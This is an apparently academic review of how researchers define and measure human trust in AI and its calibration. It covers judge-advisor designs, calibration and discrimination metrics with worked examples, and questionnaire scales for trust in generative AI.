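# Measuring trust and its calibration in extended human-AI collaboration

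## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in an AI is a user's attitude or expectation that the AI will help them reach a goal, when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something by depending on it. Researchers who study human-AI collaboration measure this attitude, compare it with the system's performance, and record what users then do. Suppose an analyst spends an afternoon drafting a market report with a conversational AI, over twenty exchanges. At the eighth, she notices that a growth figure has no source, and a quick search confirms that the AI invented it. She deletes the figure and finishes the report with the AI.

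She may be carrying on because she still thinks the AI is good at this work and regards the figure as a slip. Or she may no longer believe any number in the draft but have no other way to finish the report by five. The twelve remaining exchanges in the transcript might look the same in either case.

Research on industrial automation distinguishes two failures, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse, relying on automation too much, and disuse, relying on it too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the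 benefit of them. Sheridan had suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern people's dealings with machines as it does their dealings with each other. Experimenters later tested the idea on simulated process plants, where participants could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. People tended to use the controllers they trusted and reject the ones they did not. Those controllers could not explain their settings or answer questions, so these results need to be tested again on systems that converse.

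### Two definitions of trust

Most work on trust in AI takes its definition from one of two sources. One is a paper about colleagues, managers and employees by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Something must be at stake, and the other party must appear to act with a will of its own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but this does not make them more willing to bring bad news.

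Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues define it as an intention, which comes one step later in a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The analyst might believe that the AI has got most things right so far. Her attitude is the expectation that it will help her produce a good report, her intention is to use its section on competitors as it stands, and her behaviour is pasting that section in. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because workload and self-confidence also influence what people intend and do, so defining it as an intention or a behaviour would mix those influences with trust.

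The two definitions are closer than they look. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from action: a person can be willing to take a risk without taking it, and acts only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) use this comparison of trust with perceived risk to combine the two accounts. In their model, a user forms an attitude about the AI, called perceived trustworthiness, weighs it against the perceived risk, and becomes willing or unwilling to depend on the AI. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road, so she has the attitude but not the intention to depend on the system.

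Two studies can both report a rise in "trust" but have measured different things. A questionnaire item asking how much someone trusts an AI measures an attitude, while a log of what they did with its output is evidence of an intention, and only if nothing else prevented them from acting on it. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, found no single definition shared across psychology, philosophy and computer science, but most accounts distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is behaviour. They also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. A new user may have no settled view of an AI, which is different from believing that it may act against her interests.

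The two accounts still disagree about intention. Mayer and colleagues require a trusted party that seems to have a will, while Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions beyond the purpose its designers gave it, though people readily attribute motives to machines that speak. It is therefore unclear how much of trust between people, such as faith in the other's goodwill, carries over to a chatbot. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers some evidence from participants who made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking with an AI. Of the several dimensions of trust in the analysis, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it. The association was modest (a coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04) and comes from one kind of decision, so perceived goodwill may still matter.

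### What the AI deserves and what the user does

An AI's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs in the respects the user depends on. Mayer and colleagues divide a person's perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the truster) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Each is a matter of degree, and ability is specific to a domain. Suppose 38 of the 40 sentences of prose in the analyst's draft need no correction, and 7 of the 10 figures are right. The AI is then 95% reliable as a writer and 70% reliable as a source of figures. The pooled score of 90% (45 out of 50) describes neither, and an analyst who relied on it would check the prose too much and the figures too little.

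Official documents often use "trustworthy" more broadly. The European guidelines that Tielman and colleagues cite include privacy, accountability and environmental well-being among the requirements for trustworthy AI. Some of these affect the analyst directly, as privacy does if she pastes in confidential sales data, but others hardly affect whether she should accept a paragraph.

Users seldom know how trustworthy an AI actually is, so they judge it from experience, reputation and its appearance. Experimenters can fix the AI's accuracy in advance and then assess how closely users' trust matches its trustworthiness. Researchers call this match trust calibration.

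Reliance is observable behaviour, such as adopting the AI's answer or leaving its work unchecked. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. People can rely on an AI they don't trust, or trust an AI without relying on it.

An analyst who doubts every number in an AI-written draft may still send it if she has twenty minutes left and an hour's worth of figures to verify. She is relying on the AI without trusting it, so an observer who inferred her trust from her behaviour would overestimate it. Mayer and colleagues noticed that people likewise cooperate with colleagues they distrust when they lack an alternative. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have little trust in an AI system and still have to rely on it.

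Or she may be confident that the AI would write a good conclusion but write it herself because she enjoys that part of the job. She then trusts the AI without relying on it, and the same observer would underestimate her trust. Lee and See describe an industrial version, in which operators trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Time pressure seems to reduce the operators' reliance on automation but increase the analyst's reliance on the AI. Operators had to switch a controller on, so in a hurry they could stay on manual control, whereas the AI's draft is already on the analyst's screen, and when rushed she leaves it there unchecked.

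Transcripts of real conversations don't show whether a user who accepts an answer trusts it. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to AI answers. When the answer contained a checkable claim and the user engaged with it, users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Biswas and Lin label the rest "accepting", which means only that the user went on without a visible check or challenge. Some of those users may have looked the claim up elsewhere or privately disbelieved it, so the remaining 71.3% is not a rate of trust.

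### The judge-advisor design

To tell whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. Psychologists developed the judge-advisor design to study advice between people, and it provides this information by asking for an answer before giving advice. A participant (the judge) answers a question, receives an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the judge first puts a city's population at 200,000, the advisor proposes 300,000 and the judge settles on 250,000, the judge has moved halfway to the advice. Without the first estimate, a final answer that matched the advice might reflect influence or what the judge thought all along. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis criticise measures of simple agreement with an AI. They reviewed 22 studies on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, and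 20 of these used a sequential procedure, in which participants decide in more than one step.

The design makes results easier to interpret by omitting much of the context of advice in organisations. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles. In the typical experiment it describes, participants see an anonymous stranger's opinion whether they want it or not, decide within minutes, and have no past or future with the advisor. Usually only a small payment is at stake. In organisations, the parties generally know each other, the decision can take months, and a person's reputation may depend on it. Researchers study that setting mainly with surveys, interviews and archives, which are closer to working life but make cause and effect harder to establish.

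Some recent experiments replace the single piece of advice used in earlier studies with a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers controlled how often the assistant was right by assigning it a position to argue for in every conversation.

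Even this version fits the analyst's afternoon awkwardly, because she asked the AI to write a section she had not attempted and so has no first answer to compare with the result. The design suits questions with a known answer much better than open-ended work, where researchers have to look for reliance in what a user edits, checks or leaves alone.

### Turns, sessions and relationships

Trust can change over a turn (one exchange of messages), a session (one continuous sitting) or a relationship (repeated use over days or months). The analyst found the invented figure at turn eight of a session. If she drafts a report this way every month, that session is part of a relationship.

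Results from one timescale may not hold on another. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked with a voice agent in ten daily sessions of about five minutes, or 20 to 25 turns, and rated each session afterwards. Students enjoyed sessions more when the conversation was good, but good conversation one day did not predict more enjoyment the next. Students' sense that the agent remembered them did predict greater comfort with personal topics in the following session, and that comfort was associated with more enjoyment. The study concerned friendly chat and did not measure trust in an AI's work, but it gives reason to doubt that researchers can learn about a relationship by extrapolating from one session.

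Averages over turns can also hide differences between conversations. Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers overall, but more than 70% in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges. Conversations may be getting longer, too. The median in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of real-world conversations with AI, is 8 turns, compared with 2 in the older WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M datasets. Part of that difference could come from who contributed to each dataset, but *ThoughtTrace* also suggests that use is moving towards sustained work such as coding, research and planning.

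### What a long conversation adds to advice

Over twenty turns the analyst can ask where a figure came from or test the AI with a question whose answer she knows, which the recipient of a single estimate cannot do. Jones and colleagues note that conversation could improve or worsen calibration, since it reveals more about an advisor's competence but also leaves more room for rhetoric and appeals to authority. In one of their experiments the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. It persuaded 42% of those who conversed with it and 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint. The hint gave no reasons, so the comparison cannot show whether a written argument would have been as persuasive as the conversation. Questioning the AI is also of limited use because, as Biswas and Lin point out, a request for confirmation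 goes back to the system that made the claim. The AI's reply to "Are you sure?" is therefore not independent evidence.

Earlier turns also affect how much people trust later ones. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop, in which people observe a system by relying on it, and what they observe changes how much they trust and use it. The loop can hide faults, because people monitor a highly trusted system less and their trust may keep growing despite occasional failures. Seven good turns may be why the analyst did not check the numbers more closely, though she might have trusted the assistant without them. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants' reliance on the assistant was high from the first conversations and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, although the researchers had expected them to start out wary and come to trust it more.

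That evidence can arrive late. If the invented figure entered the draft at turn two, six turns of work depend on it by the time the analyst notices, and deleting the number does not fix a recommendation based on it. A trust rating at turn five would have recorded her confidence before she knew about the error. In experiments, researchers can provide such outside information, called ground-truth feedback, by showing participants the correct answer as soon as each conversation ends. The analyst got hers only because she happened to run a search.

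Finally, the AI adapts to the user. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examines debates between people and language models on 50 controversial topics, tracking both sides' stances at every turn because either may shift. Suppose the analyst says at turn ten that she expects slow growth, and the AI's next draft argues for it. She and the AI now agree, but she has taken no advice. A judge-advisor experiment prevents the AI from adapting in this way by fixing the advice beforehand, but in a long collaboration a researcher has to establish whose position changed before counting agreement as reliance.

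## Trust level and trust calibration

A user's trust level is how much they trust an AI at a given moment. Their trust calibration is how closely that level matches how trustworthy the AI is, so it can't be measured from the trust level alone. Suppose the analyst thought any figure in the draft had a 90% chance of being right before she found the invented one, and now thinks 70%. Her trust level has fallen by 20 points. If the AI gets 70% of its figures right, she is now perfectly calibrated. If it gets 95% right, her trust was 5 points too low and is now 25 points too low. If it gets 80% right, her trust was 10 points too high and is now 10 points too low, so her calibration has not improved.

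A researcher who recorded only the fall could not tell these cases apart. An experiment showing that a feature "increased trust" has the same problem, because the increase is an improvement only if users trusted the system too little before. Yet Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that much of the research on explainable AI (systems that show reasons for their outputs) tests whether explanations raise trust. Calibration can also change while the level of trust stays the same. If a software update makes the AI worse and the analyst doesn't notice, her trust stays at 70% but becomes less well calibrated.

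### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a user's trust (vertical axis) against the system's capability (horizontal axis). Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Above the diagonal is overtrust, and below it is what they call distrust. "Undertrust" is a safer word, since a user can trust a 95% reliable AI as if it were 80% reliable without suspecting it of working against her.

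Resolution is how precisely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when it summarises a document, 70% when it supplies figures and 40% when it cites sources. A user who trusts it at 72%, 70% and 65% on these tasks has poor resolution, because a 55-point range of capability has become a 7-point range of trust. Another user, who trusts it at 75%, 50% and 20%, has excellent resolution but poor calibration. His trust is 20 points too low on every task, so a single upward adjustment would correct all three.

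Specificity is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and between points in time. With high functional specificity, a user judges each of the system's functions separately, while with low functional specificity she has one opinion of "the AI". With high temporal specificity, her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, while with low temporal specificity it reflects only long-term changes.

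People seem to find it hard to adjust their trust promptly when a system changes, which is what high temporal specificity requires. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues) reviews studies in which trust at one moment strongly predicts trust at the next, and in which trust can change long after the system does. Most of those studies used systems of constant reliability, so they give only indirect evidence about an AI that gets worse halfway through a conversation. Researchers have to compute calibration error separately for each turn to observe such a lag directly.

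### Three users of the same AI

Suppose a user estimates the percentage chance that each answer is correct. The user is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers they trust at 70% are correct, and the same holds for every other level of trust they use. Researchers summarise departures from this ideal in several ways.

The simplest is the signed gap:

signed gap = average trust − proportion of answers that are correct

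A positive gap means overtrust, and a negative gap means undertrust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that computes such a gap while people use it. A user counts as well calibrated if the gap is no larger than a set threshold in either direction. The threshold is a design choice, and they recommend a lower one where mistakes are more dangerous.

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the answers into groups by how much the user trusted them:

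ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |tₖ − aₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, tₖ is the average trust in that group and aₖ is the proportion of its answers that are correct. Because the formula takes absolute values, overtrust in one group cannot cancel undertrust in another. For the same reason, the result does not show which of the two occurred.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups:

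Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the user's trust in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose an AI gets 7 of 10 answers right. User A reports 70% trust in every answer. User B reports 90% trust in each right answer and 20% in each wrong one. User C reports 95% trust in all ten.

| User | Average trust | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
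|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 69% | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1.0 |
| C | 95% | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

A's answers form a single group with 70% trust and 70% correct, so A's calibration error is zero. B's answers form two groups, seven right answers with an error of 0.10 and three wrong ones with an error of 0.20, so B's calibration error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.13. The Brier score averages the squared errors on individual answers. A's errors are 0.3 on each right answer and 0.7 on each wrong one, which gives a score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. B's score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.019.

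The last column measures discrimination, the ability to trust correct outputs more than incorrect ones. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a user trusts a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B always trusts the right answer more, so B scores 1. A and C trust every answer equally, so they score 0.5, the same as guessing.

A has the lowest calibration error of the three, but A's trust is of little use for deciding which answers to check. If each user checks every answer they trust at less than 80%, A checks all ten, B checks only the three wrong ones, and C checks none and accepts three wrong answers. A's and B's average trust levels differ by one point, so a study that reported only average trust would show almost no difference between them.

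B has the best Brier score because the measure reflects both calibration and discrimination. When an AI is right 70% of the time, a user who trusts every answer equally cannot score better than 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is A's score. C's overtrust adds 0.25² to that. A user can score below 0.21 only by distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Brier scores are also hard to compare across AIs. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a user who trusts every answer at 95% scores 0.0475 with no ability to spot an error.

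The two measures also reward different behaviour. On average, a person gets the best Brier score by reporting how likely they really think each answer is to be correct, but they could get a low calibration error by ignoring the answers and reporting the AI's overall success rate every time.

Calibration error is also unreliable in small samples. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, exactly seven out of ten will be right only about 27% of the time. A user who correctly estimates that chance at 70% would therefore show some error in nearly three out of four sets of ten answers, which makes the measure hard to use on one person in one short conversation.

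### Right on average, wrong for each task

The analyst's draft had a pooled score of 90%, with 95% of its 40 sentences of prose and 70% of its 10 figures right. If she trusts everything in it at 90%, her signed gap is zero, and so is her calibration error, because all 50 items fall in the same group. But her trust is 5 points too low for the prose and 20 points too high for the figures. Neither measure shows that her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity.

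A researcher can find the fault by grouping items by type of task instead of by trust. The error is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. *Learning to Trust* (2026) instead groups answers by the confidence score that the AI displayed, and within each group compares how often the AI was right with how often participants believed it was. This shows whether people interpret the AI's confidence scores correctly. Researchers who report a calibration error should therefore say how they grouped the items, because the same user can have an error of zero under one grouping and a sizeable error under another.

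An AI that performs poorly on average may still deserve considerable trust on particular tasks. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, but is more likely to be right on some kinds of case than on others. For instance, it might assess 9 in 10 salaried loan applicants correctly but only 1 in 10 self-employed applicants. A loan officer who knows this can use the model for salaried applicants. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its general performance than on whether the user can see what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

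### Right by luck

Suppose the analyst trusts the AI's figures at 70% because the interface looks professional, and 70% of them happen to be right. She would score as perfectly calibrated on every measure, even though her trust does not depend on the figures' accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, because they consider trust warranted only if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. They also give the example of an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often occur together because a company with a large budget can afford both, but the interface does not make the predictions correct. A user who trusts the model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model never fails her. If the company puts a cheaper model behind the same interface, she may trust it just as much, because the interface she relied on has not changed.

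Jacovi and colleagues describe a three-step experiment based on this definition. Researchers measure trust, change the system's actual trustworthiness, perhaps by handicapping the system or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If the experimenters cut the accuracy of the AI's figures from 70% to 40% and the analyst still trusts them at 70%, the original match between trust and accuracy was luck.

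This test works only if the user has an opportunity to notice the change. Someone who trusts an AI because it did well in a careful independent evaluation has warranted trust by this definition, since the AI's ability produced the result. But her trust would not change if an experimenter then secretly handicapped the system and she saw only two or three of its answers. Passing the test also doesn't mean that a user is well calibrated. If her trust falls from 95% to 65% while the AI's accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, both have dropped by 30 points, but her trust was 25 points too high throughout.

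### Why a 5 out of 7 is not 70%

The worked examples assume that users state their trust as a probability. Many studies instead use questionnaires, in which people rate statements about the AI on a scale such as 1 to 7. A rating of 5 could be converted to a probability as 5 / 7, or 71%, or by measuring from the bottom of the scale, as (5 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 67%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the user appears slightly overtrusting under the first conversion and slightly undertrusting under the second, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Both conversions also assume that every step on the scale represents the same amount of trust, which may not be true.

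A 5 on a trust scale does not predict how often an AI will be right, so a better conversion formula would not solve the problem. An estimate of "70%" implies that about seven in ten such answers will be right, which can be checked. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) notes that trust scales often combine questions about whether people trust an AI with questions about its capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. People's trust can also depend on whether an AI seems ethical and sincere. Two users might both average 5, one because he thinks the AI is accurate but insincere, and the other because she thinks it is well-meaning but often wrong. Only their views on its accuracy can be compared with a success rate.

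People may not separate these ideas as neatly as researchers do. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. For each of 15 cases, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. They had difficulty telling the three apart. So when people are asked how much they trust a single prediction, they may often estimate its accuracy instead, although their ratings still aren't necessarily probabilities.

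A 7-point scale cannot show whether users trust the AI too much. The easiest remedy is to ask users how many of the next ten answers they expect to be right. Researchers can still use the ratings to find out whether users trust right answers more than wrong ones by computing AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Calibration also depends on how the AI's trustworthiness is measured. Ventura and colleagues used several benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases each participant saw, its precision (the proportion of its cancer warnings that are right) and its recall (the proportion of cancers it catches). Suppose 5 of 15 lesions are cancerous, and the AI flags 8 lesions, of which 4 are cancers. Its accuracy is 67% (it is right on 10 of the 15), its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. A participant who trusts it at 67% is perfectly calibrated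 if the benchmark is accuracy, overtrusting if it is precision and undertrusting if it is recall. The right benchmark depends on what she is using the AI for. Someone deciding whether to worry about a warning needs the precision, and someone deciding whether to relax because there was no warning needs to know how many cancers the AI misses.

Outside an experiment, researchers may have to estimate both the user's trust and the AI's trustworthiness. The chatbot that Ding and colleagues built estimates trust mostly from whether the user accepts the AI's outputs (about 85% of the weight) and only slightly from her own ratings. It would therefore count an analyst as trusting if she accepted a doubtful draft because she was out of time. It estimates trustworthiness from a general benchmark score, which it adjusts when a human observer records events that seem relevant. If both estimates are wrong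 in the same direction, the gap between them can be zero even when the user's trust is badly calibrated. After 144 logged steps of use, Ding and colleagues concluded that such a system should work from the underlying evidence rather than the difference between two scores. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and object that many real decisions have no known correct answer to calibrate against.

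### What language models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of scales by asking for probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers also computed each model's internal confidence from its outputs, as a probability, but did not show it to participants.

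They then checked both people's estimates and the models' confidence against whether the answers were correct. They call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The "matched wording" columns come from a later experiment.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people | AUC: people, matched wording |
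|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was roughly twice the model's or more, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. On the trivia questions, people were almost as well calibrated as the model but little better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They resembled user A more than user C, and reporting only calibration error would have hidden this problem.

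The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues selected them so that low- and high-confidence answers were about equally common. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 85% on the full set to 63% on the selected questions, and participants may have expected something like its usual accuracy. But PaLM2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people's calibration error was highest for PaLM2.

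The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising correct answers. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the extra trust was unwarranted, because the length of the text caused it. Explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched that confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows.

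This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three confidence levels to give good results on the same data. The improvement does not depend entirely on that choice. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.20 and AUC averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with the default explanations.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their calibration but did not make these answers more accurate. Participants could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to choose a better answer. The analyst, by contrast, could look up the growth figure when she came to doubt it.

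These models are now several generations old, and participants judged separate answers outside a conversation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found a similar weakness in a joint task. Its 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, and judged whether the AI had picked the piece the person meant. Participants who saw only the AI's ordinary message accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

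When the message described the chosen piece precisely and also expressed doubt on turns that the researchers knew to be wrong, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. A deployed AI would not have that information about which turns are wrong. In another condition, the expressions of doubt were based on the AI's own measured uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its errors (an AUC of about 0.55). Participants deferred to the doubt wherever it appeared, and it did not improve their decisions.

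## Asking users: questionnaires and ratings at every turn

The most direct way to find out how much people trust an AI is to ask them. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. A long questionnaire interrupts the work, so researchers usually give it once, at the end of a task. A single question can follow every exchange, but each answer is a noisier measurement than a score from a long questionnaire.

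### How researchers built the main scales

The most popular scale comes from research on automated machinery. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to base the scale on how people use words instead of on a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words on a long list had to do with trust, and their own descriptions of trust supplied more. Another 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Then 30 people rated how similar 30 of the words were to each other, pair by pair. Jian and colleagues sorted these 30 words into clusters and based 12 statements on the clusters. For instance, "deception", "lie" and "phony" fell into one cluster, which became "The system is deceptive".

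People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output". Researchers who study AI often just replace "the system" with "the AI".

The journal version of the scale appeared in 2000 and became standard before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, note that Jian and colleagues tested words, but it is unclear whether they ever tested the finished statements. The reviewers also found no test of the scale's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale skews ratings towards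 the positive end. An average slightly above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

McGrath and colleagues (2025) supplied some of the missing tests in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In each of two studies, 270 people read a description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that either performed well or badly, or treated its users with or without integrity. Average trust was between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, and trust scores predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But nobody in these studies used a system, and a scale that separates a good AI from a bad one may miss smaller changes in trust during a conversation.

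Körber's 2019 questionnaire instead started from the accounts of trust by Mayer and colleagues and by Lee and See. Körber wrote 57 statements to cover these accounts and used people's answers to select the best. The questionnaire's six parts cover topics including the system's reliability, the intentions of its developers and the user's general tendency to trust automation. A researcher can use it to identify someone who finds an AI competent but doubts the company behind it. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credits Körber with testing the questionnaire's reliability and validity, but not with confirming that the statements fall into the intended groups. Körber also added two statements after the analysis, so the tests do not cover them.

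### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. The closer people rated a word to trust, the further a different set of people rated it from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95 across words. This shows that English speakers treat the two vocabularies as opposites, but not that a user who trusts an AI a great deal must distrust it very little. The analyst might agree that the AI is reliable, thinking of its prose, and also that she is suspicious of its output, thinking of the invented growth figure.

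Factor analysis addresses this by finding which of people's answers to the statements rise and fall together, and how many underlying attitudes would account for the pattern. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a model with one. On RMSEA, a common measure of misfit that should ideally be below 0.06, the one-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. The two-factor model still fits poorly by this measure, although it met the usual standard on two others. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors.

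The distrust statements may also form a separate group because of their wording. They are all negative, while the trust statements are all positive. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others miss the change of direction, so the statements could split into two groups even if people had only one attitude. Both teams accept that this is possible, but they disagree about scoring. McGrath and colleagues reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 statements into one score, because the answers are highly consistent with each other. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against this and recommend two separate scores.

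Their own averages do not settle the matter:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Vehicle, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Vehicle, apparent failure to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Trust is 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust is 2.50 points higher. For the vehicle, the differences are 2.04 and 2.05. We would expect similar averages if trust and distrust were exact opposites. However, the videos showed AIs that did everything right or made glaring mistakes, and the argument for scoring trust and distrust separately is strongest for an AI that does some things well and others badly. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes good poems but cites scientific literature inaccurately, which gives a user reason to both trust and distrust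 it.

Combining the scores can hide a user who scores high on both trust and distrust. Suppose the analyst averages 5 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements. Reversing her distrust score gives 3, so her combined score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.17. A newcomer with no strong opinion might average 3 on trust and 2.2 on distrust, which gives the same combined score, (7 × 3 + 5 × 5.8) / 12 = 4.17. Reporting the two scores separately requires no extra questions, so it is safer even if trust and distrust turn out to be a single attitude.

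### Scales for generative AI

Recent scales add questions about the social side of talking to an AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws its statements from interviews and from existing scales about technology and personal relationships. The researchers used answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to cut 72 candidate statements to 22, which form four groups, and confirmed the grouping with 1,426 other people. Competence trust includes "The AI is reliable", affective trust includes "AI is my close friend", and benevolence and integrity covers matters such as whether the AI would keep a confidence. The fourth group is perceived risk, and four of its five statements come from the distrust half of the scale by Jian and colleagues.

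Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, structure trust differently. Their ten-item scale, evaluated with 934 people, covers trust in what the AI can do, trust in how it relates to the user, and trust based on explanations and sources the user can check. Privacy, accountability and the stakes of a task came up in their interviews, but they treat these as considerations that surround trust and leave them out of the scale. Sun and colleagues include risk, so a user who is impressed by an AI but worried about it could score high on Lai and colleagues' scale and middling on Sun and colleagues'. Lai and colleagues list several more scales from 2025 and 2026, whose dimensions range from "symbolic bonding" to "user control", so researchers have not yet agreed on what belongs in a measure of trust in generative AI.

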